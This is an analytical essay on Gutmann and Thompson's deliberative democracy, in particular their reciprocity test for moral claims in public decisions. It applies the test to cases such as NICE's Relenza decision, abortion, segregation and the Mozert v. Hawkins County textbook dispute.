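# Reciprocity and provisionality: Gutmann and Thompson's tests for moral claims in public decisions

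## What problem were these principles written to solve?

Deliberative democracy is a family of theories in political philosophy which hold that votes alone do not justify a law, and that the people who make it also owe reasons to the people who must obey it. Aristotle defended public argument among citizens about their laws, and in the twentieth century the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas did more than anyone to revive the idea. Amy Gutmann, a political theorist at Princeton who later became president of the University of Pennsylvania, and Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, developed a version with unusually definite rules. They specified what kind of reasons citizens owe one another, who must hear those reasons, who must answer for the decision, and why everyone must remain free to challenge it afterwards.

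Gutmann and Thompson developed the theory over about fifteen years. Their article *Moral Conflict and Political Consensus* appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 1990. The book *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) gave the full statement and applied their principles to abortion, welfare reform, affirmative action and other live disputes. *Deliberative Democracy Beyond Process* and *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?*, both published in 2002, dealt with the standing of the principles themselves. The second was the French version of *Why Deliberative Democracy Is Different*, an essay first printed in 2000. Their book *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004) collects the earlier pieces after an opening chapter, *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, which defines deliberative democracy as government in which citizens, as free equals, and their representatives justify their decisions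 to one another. The reasons must be "mutually acceptable and generally accessible", and the conclusions bind everyone now but stay "open to challenge in the future".

### Why people go on disagreeing

A legislature cannot put off having a law on abortion until its citizens agree, because if it passes nothing, the old law still binds people. Whatever the state does, some of its members will have to live under a rule they think is morally wrong. This is hard because some of them will have thought the question through carefully and in good faith. Gutmann and Thompson think the basic problem for any theory of democracy is how to reach a binding decision in a morally defensible way while the moral conflict continues.

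Gutmann and Thompson trace moral conflict to four sources. The first is scarcity. If there were enough donor organs for everyone, nobody would have to argue about who gets the next one. The second is limited generosity, since few people are wholly altruistic when they argue about defence spending or health care. The third is incompatible moral values, which would cause disagreement even among perfectly unselfish people in a society of abundance. They would still face the question of abortion, where the value of life conflicts with the value of liberty, and they would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for security. The fourth is incomplete understanding, since people make up their minds with partial knowledge of the facts, of each other, and quite often of themselves.

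In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 1*, the first article in a short series for the website openDemocracy, Gutmann and Thompson call these sources of moral disagreement "ineradicable". The word matters because a theorist who thought that moral disagreement came only from inequality could hope to end it by ending inequality, and would then need no theory of how to live with it. The political theorist Peter Berkowitz (1996), in *The Debating Society*, a long and mostly hostile review of *Democracy and Disagreement*, credits Gutmann and Thompson with criticizing fellow egalitarians for this hope.

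Public argument helps with each of these problems in a different way. It cannot produce more organs, but a patient who loses out may accept the decision as legitimate if the people who made it weighed every claim on its merits and not by the bargaining power behind it. Part 2 of the series adds that this shared acceptance makes it easier to work together on finding more organs. Argument cannot make life and liberty compatible either, but it can help people tell a real clash of values from a misunderstanding, which better information might clear up, or from a conflict of interests, which they could settle by bargaining, as part 4 points out. When understanding is incomplete, people who argue may find out that they were mistaken, whereas people who bargain may learn how to get more of what they want.

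Limited generosity is the weakest part of the account. Gutmann and Thompson hold that people who must offer moral reasons will usually take a broader view than people who only trade power. In part 3 they present this as the only assumption they think they need, though they add that a lot depends on how informed, equal and open-minded the participants are. Berkowitz thinks that even the diagnosis is too kind, because it includes only a lack of generosity and leaves out pride, envy, the wish to dominate and the pleasure some people take in cruelty, all of which can easily drown out an argument. This is a fair complaint about how much deliberation can achieve. It is a weaker objection to the statement of the problem, because the hard part is the disagreement that would remain among decent people, which envy and cruelty do not explain.

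### Counting preferences or asking for reasons

Gutmann and Thompson use the term *aggregative conception* for any view of democracy on which officials settle disagreements by combining people's preferences, through votes or cost-benefit analysis, without asking for the reasons behind them. In the majoritarian form, the people or their representatives vote, and an election works much like a market in which parties offer products, voters choose among them, and campaign debate serves as advertising. In the other form, which descends from classical utilitarianism and welfare economics, analysts use preferences to calculate which policy should bring the greatest overall benefit. They don't ask people to justify their preferences, but they may correct those that rest on false information. They may also repair a cyclical majority, where most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer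 C to A.

Under the deliberative conception, a citizen who wants a law to bind other people has to turn that preference into a *claim* by giving a reason why the law should bind them. Citizens still vote at the end, and Gutmann (2001) says in *An Interview with Amy Gutmann* that the theory does not reject voting or bargaining. The theory adds standards by which citizens can assess the preferences that go into the vote, and it gives them a chance to change their own.

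Gutmann and Thompson concede quite a lot to defenders of aggregation. Aggregation yields a determinate result, so officials know what to do after an election or a cost-benefit study. They say this is true at least in principle, and the qualification is needed because with a cyclical majority every option loses to some other. Aggregation also relies on procedures that few people dispute, and it is less paternalistic because nobody judges whether what citizens want is noble or base. Deliberation does worse in all three respects. Gutmann and Thompson admit in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that argument has no natural stopping point short of consensus, which hardly ever arrives, so deliberators must use some other procedure, usually a vote, to finish. Deliberators also have to appeal to openly moral principles that some fellow citizens do not accept.

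Despite these advantages, Gutmann and Thompson make two charges against aggregation. The first is that it takes the existing distribution of power as its baseline. What people ask for depends partly on what they have and what they have learned to expect, so a method that starts from their present preferences also starts from present inequalities and may entrench them. A defender of majority rule can reply that the poor have as many votes each as the rich and can vote for redistribution. A narrower version of Gutmann and Thompson's point survives this reply. Someone who only counts preferences has no principle for judging whether the distribution is fair, and no process through which citizens might come to see it differently.

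The other charge is that aggregation gives citizens no way to challenge the method itself. If someone objects to using cost-benefit analysis for decisions about life and health, the analyst can include the objection as one more weighted preference, but this doesn't address the claim that such decisions shouldn't be made by that kind of calculation. Officials in Oregon faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when their ranking of treatments for poor patients placed capping a tooth well above removing an appendix.

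This charge applies to majority voting as well as to cost-benefit analysis. A country can hold a referendum on its electoral system, but the referendum also needs a counting rule, and counting the votes does not justify that rule. Majoritarians can defend it by appealing to equality and fairness, but when they make those arguments to people who doubt them, they are deliberating. So the charge seems to prove that a democracy needs deliberation somewhere. It does not prove that every decision needs deliberation, and Gutmann and Thompson do not make that claim. They allow bargaining among interest groups, and even secret operations on executive orders, provided that someone justifies the use of these methods at some point in a deliberative process.

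### A theory about other theories

Counting is appealing partly because it seems to take no side among moral theories, so any replacement for it has to address whether it takes a side. Gutmann and Thompson address this by distinguishing two levels of theory. A *first-order theory* is an attempt to resolve moral disagreement by showing that one set of principles is right and its rivals wrong. Their examples are utilitarianism (maximise overall welfare), libertarianism (protect each person's liberty from interference), liberal egalitarianism (do not let people's shares depend on their natural endowments) and communitarianism (put the community's conception of the good ahead of abstract justice).

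The people who disagree are the adherents of these theories, so telling them that one theory is right just repeats the disagreement. Adherents of the same theory also disagree with each other. Gutmann and Thompson note in the French essay that utilitarians disagree over whether to maximise total or average welfare, and libertarians over how far parents should control their children's education. A first-order theorist who wants to apply a theory in politics must therefore either impose it, which is not democratic, or submit it to the voters, which makes it one of the options they choose between and no longer the standard for choosing.

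Deliberative democracy is meant to be a *second-order theory*, which is a theory of how to deal with conflicts among moral theories. Such a theory succeeds if it can justify its conclusions to everyone they would bind, and the conclusion may be that nobody can settle the dispute for now. A person can hold a second-order theory and remain a utilitarian or a libertarian on most questions.

Gutmann and Thompson classify majority rule slightly differently in different texts. In the French essay they divide its defenders into two groups. A *pure proceduralist* treats majority rule as the moral ground of law, so that a measure is right because the majority passed it. This makes majority rule another first-order theory, in competition with utility and liberty. A *conditional proceduralist* values the procedure only as a means to something else, such as stability or legitimacy. This view is second-order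 and allows that a majority might do something unjust, but it contains no principle to explain what the injustice was. In the 2004 chapter they list aggregative conceptions among second-order theories without making this division. The earlier treatment is more careful because it explains why a theorist cannot avoid the moral argument by appealing to procedure.

In Gutmann and Thompson's view, relying on a constitution does not work either. Part 1 of the openDemocracy series describes constitutionalists as trying to take fundamental values out of ordinary politics and hand them to a body like the US Supreme Court. But citizens also disagree about which values are fundamental and what those values require.

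The theory has to be second-order, so that it doesn't reject its rivals at the start, but it also needs enough moral substance to condemn a bad result of a good procedure. The essay's test case is a law that makes everyone worship in the manner of the majority religion. A majority could pass such a law openly, after full discussion, through representatives who answer to the voters. A pure proceduralist would have to call the law justified, but Gutmann and Thompson want to be able to say it isn't.

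### The six principles

Gutmann and Thompson propose six principles. Reciprocity, publicity and accountability govern the conditions under which people deliberate. Basic liberty, basic opportunity and fair opportunity govern the content of deliberation by limiting what people may decide.

- **Reciprocity.** People who impose a law on one another owe each other reasons that those seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept.
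- **Publicity.** They must give these reasons in public, and anyone who wants to keep something secret must publicly justify the secrecy.
- **Accountability.** Those who decide for others must answer to all their *moral constituents*, meaning everyone the decision binds or affects, including people who cannot vote on it, such as foreigners who have to live with another country's exported toxic waste.
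- **Basic liberty.** Government must protect the physical and mental integrity of each person, through such guarantees as free speech, freedom of religion and conscience, due process and equal protection of the law.
- **Basic opportunity.** Government must help each person to the things a decent life and a real choice among good lives depend on, typically adequate health care, education, security, work and income.
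- **Fair opportunity.** Nobody may discriminate on morally irrelevant grounds in handing out scarce and highly valued goods, such as public office, places in higher education and desirable jobs.

Gutmann and Thompson put reciprocity first, but not as an axiom from which the rest of justice follows. They compare it to replication in science. A principle of justice is not established until its supporters have justified it in public to those it would bind, just as a laboratory result is not established until other people can reproduce it. Citizens need not keep reopening equal protection once they have argued it out at length, in the same way that physicists do not keep re-testing gravity. The comparison also implies that deliberation is necessary but not sufficient for establishing justice.

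Gutmann and Thompson derive the three content principles from reciprocity because a law can result from a faultless process and still be impossible to justify to the people it harms. A law compelling worship attacks the integrity of members of the minority, so they could not accept any reason for it while looking for fair terms of cooperation. Reciprocity therefore requires basic liberty. It also requires basic opportunity, because institutions that leave people without schooling or medical care take away their capacity to choose among good lives, and no one could justify that to them. It requires fair opportunity because officials who turn an applicant away from a post on account of race give no reason that bears on the post.

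Some democratic theorists accept all three as moral principles but want to exclude them from a theory of democracy, which they think is about procedures alone. Gutmann and Thompson reply that this is an argument about how to define democracy. If the worry is that people can reasonably dispute what liberty requires, the same is true of publicity and accountability.

The essay also supports the content principles by pointing to agreement among first-order theorists. Most already defend the core personal liberties, and most believe that everybody would have a chance of a good life under their own principles. Few would refuse this starting point, but the agreement is weaker on some points than on others. A libertarian can hope that everyone will live well and still deny that the state should pay for anyone's doctor, and the essay reports that most libertarians see no need for a distribution that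 corrects natural inequalities. The derivation from reciprocity is also uneven. It excludes compulsory worship outright, but it requires only that health care be "adequate" and leaves the level for citizens to argue about.

Berkowitz raised a more basic difficulty in 1996 when he objected that the principles "do not seem to originate in public deliberation" and that their authority does not appear to depend on what any majority thinks of them. If so, the real rulers in a deliberative democracy are moral reason and those who are good at interpreting it, and the people rule only within the limits that reason allows. He is right about where the principles came from, since Gutmann and Thompson worked them out as scholars. They answer, most fully in papers published after the review, that the principles are *morally provisional*, open to change in response to new moral arguments or evidence, and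 *politically provisional*, open to change through actual deliberation by citizens and their representatives. A citizen who rejects the principle of basic opportunity must therefore be able to argue against it in the same forums where others invoke it, and must have some prospect of winning.

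## Which preferences fail the reciprocity test, and why?

Anyone who wants to overturn one of these principles, like anyone who wants a new parking rule, has to turn a preference into a claim by giving the people it would bind a reason to accept it. In their 1990 article, Gutmann and Thompson called the rules for sorting these reasons "principles of preclusion" because they exclude some reasons before anyone weighs them against opposing ones. To be considered, a reason must be a moral one, the people who hear it must be able to assess it, and any facts it relies on must be open to challenge. It must also rest on a principle that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept.

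### The four steps

A farmer who asks for a wheat subsidy because he grows wheat is appealing to his own interests, and if he adds that farmers will otherwise block the roads, he is appealing to their power. Neither gives a taxpayer in the city a reason to think the subsidy is fair. He does give a moral reason if he argues that one bad harvest should not ruin people who feed the country, even if he is thinking mostly of his own farm. Gutmann and Thompson are not very concerned with motives. Their running example in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* is the argument that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which each side suspected the other of partisan rationalization. They think this matters less than the fact that both sides acted as if they owed their fellow citizens a justification.

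A majority is also a kind of power, so "because the majority favors the war" is not a sufficient reason by itself. Gutmann and Thompson call it merely procedural. They find a purely substantive reason, such as "the war serves the national interest," equally unsatisfactory, presumably because it doesn't explain why people who judge the national interest differently should have to go along.

A reason must also be accessible, meaning that the people addressed can understand and assess its essential content without first sharing the speaker's faith or deferring to the speaker's authority. An appeal to revelation alone fails this test, whether the revelation is, in Gutmann and Thompson's words, "divine or secular in nature". A party member who cites the founder's writings as infallible therefore fails for the same reason as a believer who cites a prophet.

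Thompson (2004), in *Public Reason and Precluded Reasons*, compares the reciprocity rule with that of John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls wanted citizens to justify basic laws by political values that people with very different outlooks can share, rather than by a *comprehensive doctrine*, a whole religious or philosophical view of life. For Thompson, an appeal to God's command fails because citizens who lack "a special link to this particular supreme being" cannot assess it, not because it belongs to a comprehensive doctrine. Citizens may appeal to the whole truth as they see it if others can appreciate that truth, even without accepting it, and if it is consistent with some liberal conception of justice. Critics complain that even this looser rule shuts out religious citizens, such as the fundamentalist parents in *Mozert v. Hawkins*, who wanted their children excused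 from using a Tennessee school's reading books.

Few citizens can check a weapons inspector's report, just as they cannot check a revelation, but Gutmann and Thompson allow citizens to rely on experts under two conditions. The experts must explain the basis of their conclusions in terms that citizens can follow, and citizens must have some independent ground for trusting them, such as a good record or a system in which other experts have reason to check their work. The second condition separates experts from prophets, who can also speak plainly. Rawls was stricter, and by Thompson's account would have excluded elaborate economic theories of general equilibrium while economists still dispute them. Gutmann and Thompson's rule is more practical, because many budgets depend on disputed economic models.

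Factual premises must also be open to challenge by generally accepted methods of inquiry. Nobody has to prove a premise before using it, but evidence must be able to overturn it. A 1999 debate in the British House of Commons illustrates this condition. Gutmann and Thompson describe the debate in *Deliberative Democracy Beyond Process*, much of which is reprinted in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004). The government had just created the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) to assess treatments for the National Health Service, and in its first review of a drug, NICE advised against paying for Relenza, a new flu treatment. Critics said that decisions like this would leave poorer patients without drugs that richer patients could buy. Defenders answered that going without Relenza would not damage anybody's basic life chances, even among patients at high risk of complications.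 They said they would support funding the drug if research showed that it reduced serious complications in those patients.

A premise can satisfy this condition and still be false, so passing the test only means that a reason deserves consideration. The claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was open to investigation in principle, although some of the evidence was secret at the time. Gutmann and Thompson accept secret evidence if there are good reasons for the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later. When people did challenge it, the case for war turned out to be poor.

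Some premises in moral arguments are not factual. *A Rawlsian Idea of Deliberative Democracy* (White, 2011) lists the questions that divide people over the destruction of human embryos. Scientists can investigate when an embryo becomes able to feel, but they cannot use the same methods to determine which facts about its development matter morally, or how to weigh its moral status against the benefits of research.

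Suppose NICE refused prescription drugs to West Indian immigrants because they are not white. Anyone can understand this reason, and it need not involve any mistake about medicine, but it still violates the principle of reciprocity. Gutmann and Thompson consider whether different circumstances could justify the decision. They imagine first that a large majority of British citizens supports it, then that the immigrants agree because they are too weak to get anything better, and then that all the parties have equal bargaining power but the people deciding are prejudiced. The decision fails in each case because the people making it do not treat the immigrants as owed a justification they could reasonably accept.

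### "Can accept", "should accept" and "cannot reasonably reject"

Gutmann and Thompson word this last step in different ways. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means* they ask for principles that people trying to find fair terms "cannot reasonably reject", two sentences later for reasons that such people should accept, and further on for reasons that free and equal persons can accept. In the French essay they ask for principles that citizens who want fair terms can reasonably accept. These wordings can produce different verdicts, even though they sound like stylistic variants.

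A hypothetical town wants to close a shopping street to cars every Saturday so that children can play there. A baker on the street expects to lose some trade. The town's principle is that safe play for children matters more than a modest loss of trade.

If a principle passes whenever someone seeking fair terms *can* accept it, the town's principle passes easily, since plenty of fair-minded bakers would accept it. But the baker may answer that nobody should have to pay for a public amenity out of their own takings, and fair-minded parents could accept that too. This test excludes bigotry and bare self-interest, but in an ordinary dispute both sides tend to pass it.

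If the test is whether such a person *should* accept the principle, someone has to decide whether the baker would be making a mistake by refusing. The two principles support opposite decisions about the street, so nobody can have a duty to treat both as decisive. At most one side passes, and the town has to settle its original argument to find out which.

If the question is whether the baker *cannot reasonably reject* the principle, the alternatives matter. The phrase comes from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who compares the objections people have to a principle with the objections others would have to its alternatives. The next street has no shops and would be just as safe for the children, so the baker has a reasonable ground for refusing and the town's claim fails. If there were no such street and the town compensated her for the lost trade, she would no longer have that ground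 and the amended claim would pass.

The ambiguity causes trouble over abortion. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* defines a deliberative disagreement as a conflict between views "none of which can be reasonably rejected". In the same year, Thompson wrote that the question of abortion cannot be resolved in politics on terms that no one could reasonably reject. If "reject" means the same thing in both places, the definition makes little sense, because it would make pro-choice and pro-life citizens alike unreasonable for rejecting each other's views.

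The two statements are consistent if rejecting a *view* means denying that it is a justification at all, while rejecting *terms* means refusing to accept them as the settlement. Each side then has to concede that the other has a real justification, but not that the other is right. On this reading, the test to apply is the French essay's "can reasonably accept". The stronger formula describes an ideal that a law might meet, but that laws on the most contested questions will not.

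This also explains why Gutmann and Thompson test reasons and principles without requiring agreement on the conclusion. Agreement is not sufficient, as the case of the immigrants who consented out of weakness shows. Nor can it be necessary, because any dissenter could then veto a change and the old law would stay in force, however poor the reasons for it. In the Relenza debate, both sides could accept that the health service should protect people's basic life chances and still disagree over whether to fund the drug. The 1996 book, as quoted by an interviewer speaking to Gutmann, advises citizens to deliberate, "seeking moral agreement when they can, and maintaining mutual respect when they cannot".

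### The verdicts

Gutmann and Thompson usually judge a case without naming a step, but most of their explanations suggest one. The table below uses the most familiar form of each claim.

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|
| The law should keep the races apart. | Fails | Principle: people whom the law marks as inferior could not accept it as a fair term of cooperation. |
| Everyone must worship in the manner of the majority's religion. | Fails | Principle: the law attacks the personal integrity of those who do not share the religion. |
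| Members of a certain group may not hold public office. | Fails | Principle: the ground of exclusion has no moral bearing on the office. |
| The law must forbid this because a revelation forbids it, and for no other reason. | Fails | Accessibility: people who do not accept the revelation cannot assess the reason. |
| Give us this, or we will use our bargaining strength against you. | Fails | Moral reason: the speaker has only described an interest and the power behind it. |
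| The law should forbid abortion, because it must protect the life of the fetus. | Passes | None failed: the value of life is a reason that opponents can recognise. |
| The law should permit abortion, because a woman must be free to decide. | Passes | None failed: the value of liberty is a reason that opponents can recognise. |

In the French essay, Gutmann and Thompson use racial segregation as their example of a *non-deliberative disagreement*, one in which people can reasonably reject one side from the standpoint of reciprocity. They think both sides of the abortion debate, by contrast, can justify their positions from that standpoint. The length or bitterness of the disputes cannot explain this difference, because both issues have divided the United States bitterly for a long time. The distinction also does not settle what opponents on abortion owe each other, including any compromise.

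Arguments for segregation can fail the test at different steps. A defender who relies on the supposed inferiority of one race makes a factual claim that does not survive ordinary methods of inquiry. A defender who relies only on scripture gives a reason that is not accessible to citizens who reject its authority. A more careful defender might say that every community is entitled to preserve its own way of life. That reason is moral, everyone can understand it, and it does not depend on false biology. It fails because black citizens were members of the same community and could not accept, as a fair term of cooperation, a principle that let other people's attachment to custom decide where they could live and learn.

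The test therefore applies to the argument for a policy rather than to the policy itself. A law that closes shops on Sundays fails if its supporters say only that God commanded a day of rest. The same law may pass if they argue that shop workers need one day off a week when their families are also free. Some supporters could offer the second argument while caring only about the first. Gutmann and Thompson have to accept this because they chose not to judge motives. Even an insincere argument about workers does some good, since opponents can answer it.

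Gutmann and Thompson object to discrimination on morally irrelevant grounds, so applying their test to public office requires deciding which grounds are relevant. Few people would object to a rule that judges must have legal training. Someone who wants to keep women or clergy out of office will insist that sex or clerical status is relevant too, and others then have to examine the reasons offered. Race can be dismissed as irrelevant immediately, but in other cases the argument is mostly about relevance, which the test does not settle.

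Gutmann and Thompson are openly unsure about another of their examples, in which a majority deliberates perfectly and then makes organ donation compulsory. Their principle of basic liberty protects bodily integrity, so it gives citizens grounds to object to the law, whereas someone who believes only in fair procedures would have to call it justified. But in the text that Farrelly reprints, Gutmann and Thompson allow that compulsory donation might not violate basic liberty, or that the principle might be flawed. The examples in the table are therefore not all equally clear. Compulsory worship fails because almost nobody who wants fair terms could defend it, but a fair-minded person could wonder how much a dead donor's bodily integrity should count against the life of someone waiting for a kidney.

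### What a failed claim loses

People may keep wanting a law even if the available reasons for it fail the reciprocity test. They may vote on that preference, since Gutmann and Thompson accept in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that citizens in elections express their will without giving reasons. They may also argue for the law publicly, because free speech is part of basic liberty, and because people who could not state a bad argument in public would never hear what was wrong with it. The only restriction is that officials may not cite the preference as the reason other people have to obey.

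Thompson argues that the requirements should weigh more heavily on officials than on citizens, and more heavily on settled majorities than on lasting minorities, because people who make a decision binding bear more responsibility for it. A pensioner does nothing wrong by telling her neighbours that the council should ban a festival because it annoys her, but a councillor who gives the same reason for the ban has failed to justify it.

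The political philosopher Michael Sandel, objecting to Rawls, asked why anyone should exclude a reason outright instead of giving it less weight. He pointed out that courts exclude some evidence because lawmakers have weighed the value of deciding on the whole truth against other values. Citizens, he argued, might do the same weighing in politics and conclude that their religious convictions matter more than civility. Thompson replies that citizens would have to do this weighing together, and so would first need a procedure that all of them could accept. He thinks excluding a reason is legitimate under three conditions: people must reach a binding collective decision, they must reach it in an institution that those it binds can reasonably accept, and the institution could not survive without the exclusion.

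The last of these conditions is hard to meet. Voters and legislators in working democracies appeal to revelation and self-interest all the time, and their parliaments have not collapsed. Thompson can answer that he is concerned with legitimacy, and that a parliament may keep functioning while it loses its legitimate authority over the people it outvotes. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes his argument depend on the standard of what people can reasonably accept, so the argument gives that standard no separate support.

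A union that demands higher wages because it can stop the trains has not given a moral reason for its demand. But a legislature may decide that unions and employers should settle wages by bargaining, because they know their industry better than ministers do and both are strong enough to protect themselves. That is a moral reason for the practice, and the union then needs no further one for each demand. In this way deliberation helps determine where bargaining is appropriate, as Gutmann and Thompson say in openDemocracy's *The purpose of deliberative democracy*.

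The bargain has to be justified to the people it binds, and the justification has to remain true. If employers become so strong that workers sign whatever they are given, the legislature can no longer say that both sides can protect themselves. Even a bargain between equals may need limits on its results, since equal bargaining power did not justify a racist refusal of treatment in the NICE example.

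### Is reciprocity like replication?

Gutmann and Thompson say that reciprocity is to justice what replication is to truth in science, and the comparison works well in one respect. A result can be true before anyone has repeated the experiment, and other scientists may still be right not to build on it yet. Similarly, Gutmann and Thompson write, in the pages that Farrelly reprints, that a principle may be correct "but simply not yet justified" as law. A reformer can therefore believe that she is right while admitting that she is not yet entitled to impose her view.

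The two practices differ in other respects. Replication can convince people who hope it will fail. A chemist who hopes to disprove a rival's result can run the experiment and still get the rival's numbers. But a slaveholder who listens to the case for abolition can remain unmoved, and no measurement will show him that he is wrong. A debate among white voters in the American South in 1850 would have failed to confirm that slavery was wrong.

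Gutmann and Thompson can reply that the debate of 1850 was a bad experiment, because the enslaved people had no voice in it and the slaveholders were not looking for fair terms. Scientists also throw out a replication when somebody has contaminated the samples. But chemists learned to keep samples clean because clean samples gave results that held up elsewhere, whereas we call the debate defective because we already believe that everyone bound by a law should have a say in it, a moral premise that no later measurement will confirm.

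Reciprocity can also endorse two opposed positions at once, as it does over abortion. If two laboratories kept confirming contradictory results, scientists would conclude that something was wrong with the theory or the equipment and keep looking for the fault. Gutmann and Thompson think that a moral conflict may stay unresolved. The analogy with science therefore gives good reason to make people defend their principles in public and let others try to refute them, but little reason to think that a principle that survives has the authority of a replicated measurement.

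### Who gets to judge

The most serious doubt about the reciprocity test concerns people who reject equal treatment, such as slaveholders and segregationists. The test counts only the acceptance of people who seek fair terms of cooperation. A segregationist's objection to equal treatment therefore does not count, because it only shows that he does not seek fair terms. But if Gutmann and Thompson choose the judges for their commitment to reciprocity, the judges' agreement gives little independent support for reciprocity.

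White quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who points out that citizens disagree about "what count as fair terms of co-operation" as well as about God and the meaning of life. A libertarian might think that fair terms consist of leaving people alone, while an egalitarian might think they include paying for each other's doctors. Both are sincere, but each could suspect the other of not looking for fair terms at all.

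Gutmann and Thompson ask how someone who rejects mutual justification in principle could justify his laws to the people they would bind, who think those laws are morally wrong. He cannot offer them a reason that they could accept, since he denies that he owes them one. In a note to the text that Farrelly reprints, they say that such critics are "hard-pressed to explain" how they could justify coercive laws at all. Gutmann and Thompson welcome the challenge from a critic who says only that some other principle of equality would be easier to justify, because that critic is already arguing on reciprocal terms.

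Gutmann and Thompson's reply works well against someone who relies on force, since he has no complaint if others decline to treat his demand as a justification. It works less well against someone who thinks his law is simply right. A strict utilitarian or a believer in natural law can give a clear reason for his law and defend it against objections, but he denies that the strength of this reason depends on whether the people bound by the law could accept it. The reply works against him only if justifying a law means justifying it *to* those people, which he disputes.

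In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson argue that officials cannot rightly decide an issue just by claiming to know what is right for their fellow citizens, because laws bind people other than those who make them, and those people are agents who take part in governing themselves. This is a moral argument about how to treat people, and they seem to regard it as one, since they describe reciprocity as an explicitly moral principle.

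The argument for reciprocity cannot persuade someone who does not care whether he treats others as free and equal, but no argument for any political morality could.

Gutmann and Thompson's method also makes their argument less circular than it first appears. In the text that Farrelly reprints, they say they justify a principle such as basic liberty by starting from core convictions and from cases where no one would reasonably deny a violation, such as racial discrimination. They then extend the principle by analogy to harder cases. On this account, the verdict on segregation is one of the starting points for the test, so it cannot also be independent evidence that the test works. That evidence has to come from harder cases, such as organ donation or the funding of an expensive drug, where people who agree about segregation do not yet know what to think.

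White would replace the test with a standard under which institutions are legitimate to the extent that reasonable citizens are sufficiently satisfied with them over time. One advantage is that a government could partly find out how well it meets this standard by asking people. But White counts only the satisfaction of *reasonable* citizens, so she too has to say who qualifies, and a segregationist she excludes could make the same complaint.

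## Does the reciprocity test treat religious and non-liberal citizens fairly?

A segregationist wants to control how other people live, so few readers will mind if the test excludes his reasons. It is harder to answer people who only want the state to exempt their own children from something. Gutmann and Thompson discussed such a case in *Democracy and Disagreement* and sided with the state.

### What happened in Hawkins County

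As the U.S. Court of Appeals recounted in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), the school board of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a new Holt, Rinehart and Winston reading series early in 1983. At the start of the next school year, Vicki Frost, a born-again Christian, found a story in her daughter's sixth-grade reader about a visit to Mars that involved telepathy. She then spent more than two hundred hours with the series and sorted her objections into seventeen categories, including evolution, magic, pacifism and "futuristic supernaturalism". She thought one poem suggested that a child could use imagination to become part of anything and so understand it better, and she considered using imagination beyond the limits set by scripture an occult practice. Bob Mozert, the father for whom the case is named, disliked the biographies of women known for their achievements outside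 the home.

For a short time, a middle-school principal let children whose parents objected leave the room during reading and work from an older textbook in the library or an office. In November 1983 the school board voted unanimously to end all such arrangements. The children then refused to read the Holt books, the schools briefly suspended several of them, and seven families sued. Most of the children ended up at home, in religious schools or in public schools outside the county, but one came back because his family could not afford anything else.

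In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Public Schools* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee stressed at the outset that the parents wanted alternative reading lessons and reimbursement for private schooling, and had not asked the county to get rid of the books. The parents won at trial. The judge ordered the schools to excuse the children from the reading period, on the understanding that their parents would teach them reading at home, and awarded the families $51,531.

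All three appeal judges voted to reverse this decision in August 1987, but for different reasons. Chief Judge Lively held that the Constitution forbids a school to make a child profess a belief or do something the child's religion prohibits, and that requiring a child to read and discuss a story does neither. The parents had produced no pupil or teacher who could testify that a child had to affirm or deny anything. Pupils were free to give the biblical view when they answered questions about a story.

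Judge Kennedy added that the county would have won even if the books burdened the parents' religion, because schools have a compelling interest in teaching children to think critically about disputed moral questions. Judge Boggs thought the burden was real. He compared the parents' belief with the old Catholic Index of Prohibited Books, which made it a mortal sin to read certain authors, and asked how a school could deny that reading was conduct. He joined the others "reluctantly" because he did not think the Supreme Court had authorised judges to make school boards justify their curriculum to each religious objector.

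### Why Gutmann and Thompson sided with the school

Of the three judges, Kennedy comes closest to Gutmann and Thompson's view. In their 1996 book, they objected that the parents' case rested on religious values that other citizens could reasonably reject. They also thought that public schools must prepare children to be citizens, and citizens who must justify laws to people of other faiths need some practice in understanding what those people think. Frost had testified that she did not want her children making critical judgments on matters where the Bible supplies the answer. Asking a school to accommodate this is a serious request under a theory in which citizens are expected to exchange and assess reasons.

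The trial record weakens the argument about citizenship. The county's rule mostly worked against educating these children for democratic life, because they left the public schools. Tennessee law barred the state from regulating textbooks or the curriculum in church schools, so many of the children were probably exposed less to other views than they would have been in a public school with a different reader. At oral argument, the board maintained that it was better for everyone if these children were not in the public schools.

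Boggs also noticed that the county had produced no evidence of harm from the earlier arrangements. The children were getting good grades. When the county's own lawyer asked its expert whether this meant they must be learning what the state wanted, the expert said that critical reading was very difficult to measure. A defender of the rule can answer that most families facing it would stay, as one family did, and that the board also had to consider future pupils. But the board would then need some evidence that the Holt books taught those pupils something about citizenship that an older reader and a civics class could not.

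### Galston's argument for the parents

William Galston, a political theorist who had worked in the Clinton White House, defended the parents in *Diversity, Toleration, and Deliberative Democracy*, an essay in a 1999 collection on Gutmann and Thompson's book. He argued that the parents did satisfy reciprocity because they would grant others the accommodation they wanted for themselves. This fits his wider view, which a reviewer in The Christian Century summarises as a principle of "maximum accommodation". On this view, the state should make room for believers whenever it can, and children are unlikely to learn tolerance if the state forces it on their parents.

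Galston separates two reasons. Frost's reason for keeping her daughter away from the Mars story is religious, and a neighbour who does not share her faith has no way to assess it. The reason for excusing the daughter can be different, for example that a school should not make a family choose between its conscience and a free education when the child can learn to read from another book. An atheist can understand and assess that reason. Similarly, legislators exempt pacifists from military service without believing that God forbids war. In 1972 the same appeals court had excused a conscientious objector from his high school's military training.

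Being willing to extend a rule to everyone is not enough to satisfy reciprocity. A father who wanted to keep his daughters illiterate might grant every other father the same right, but his claim would still fail because his daughters could not accept it as a fair term of cooperation. Reciprocity requires terms that everyone who has to live with them could accept as fair. In Hawkins County, the people affected included teachers, who taught reading throughout the day in the first four grades and would have had to decide which discussions some children should leave. They also included the children, whose interests might have differed from their parents'.

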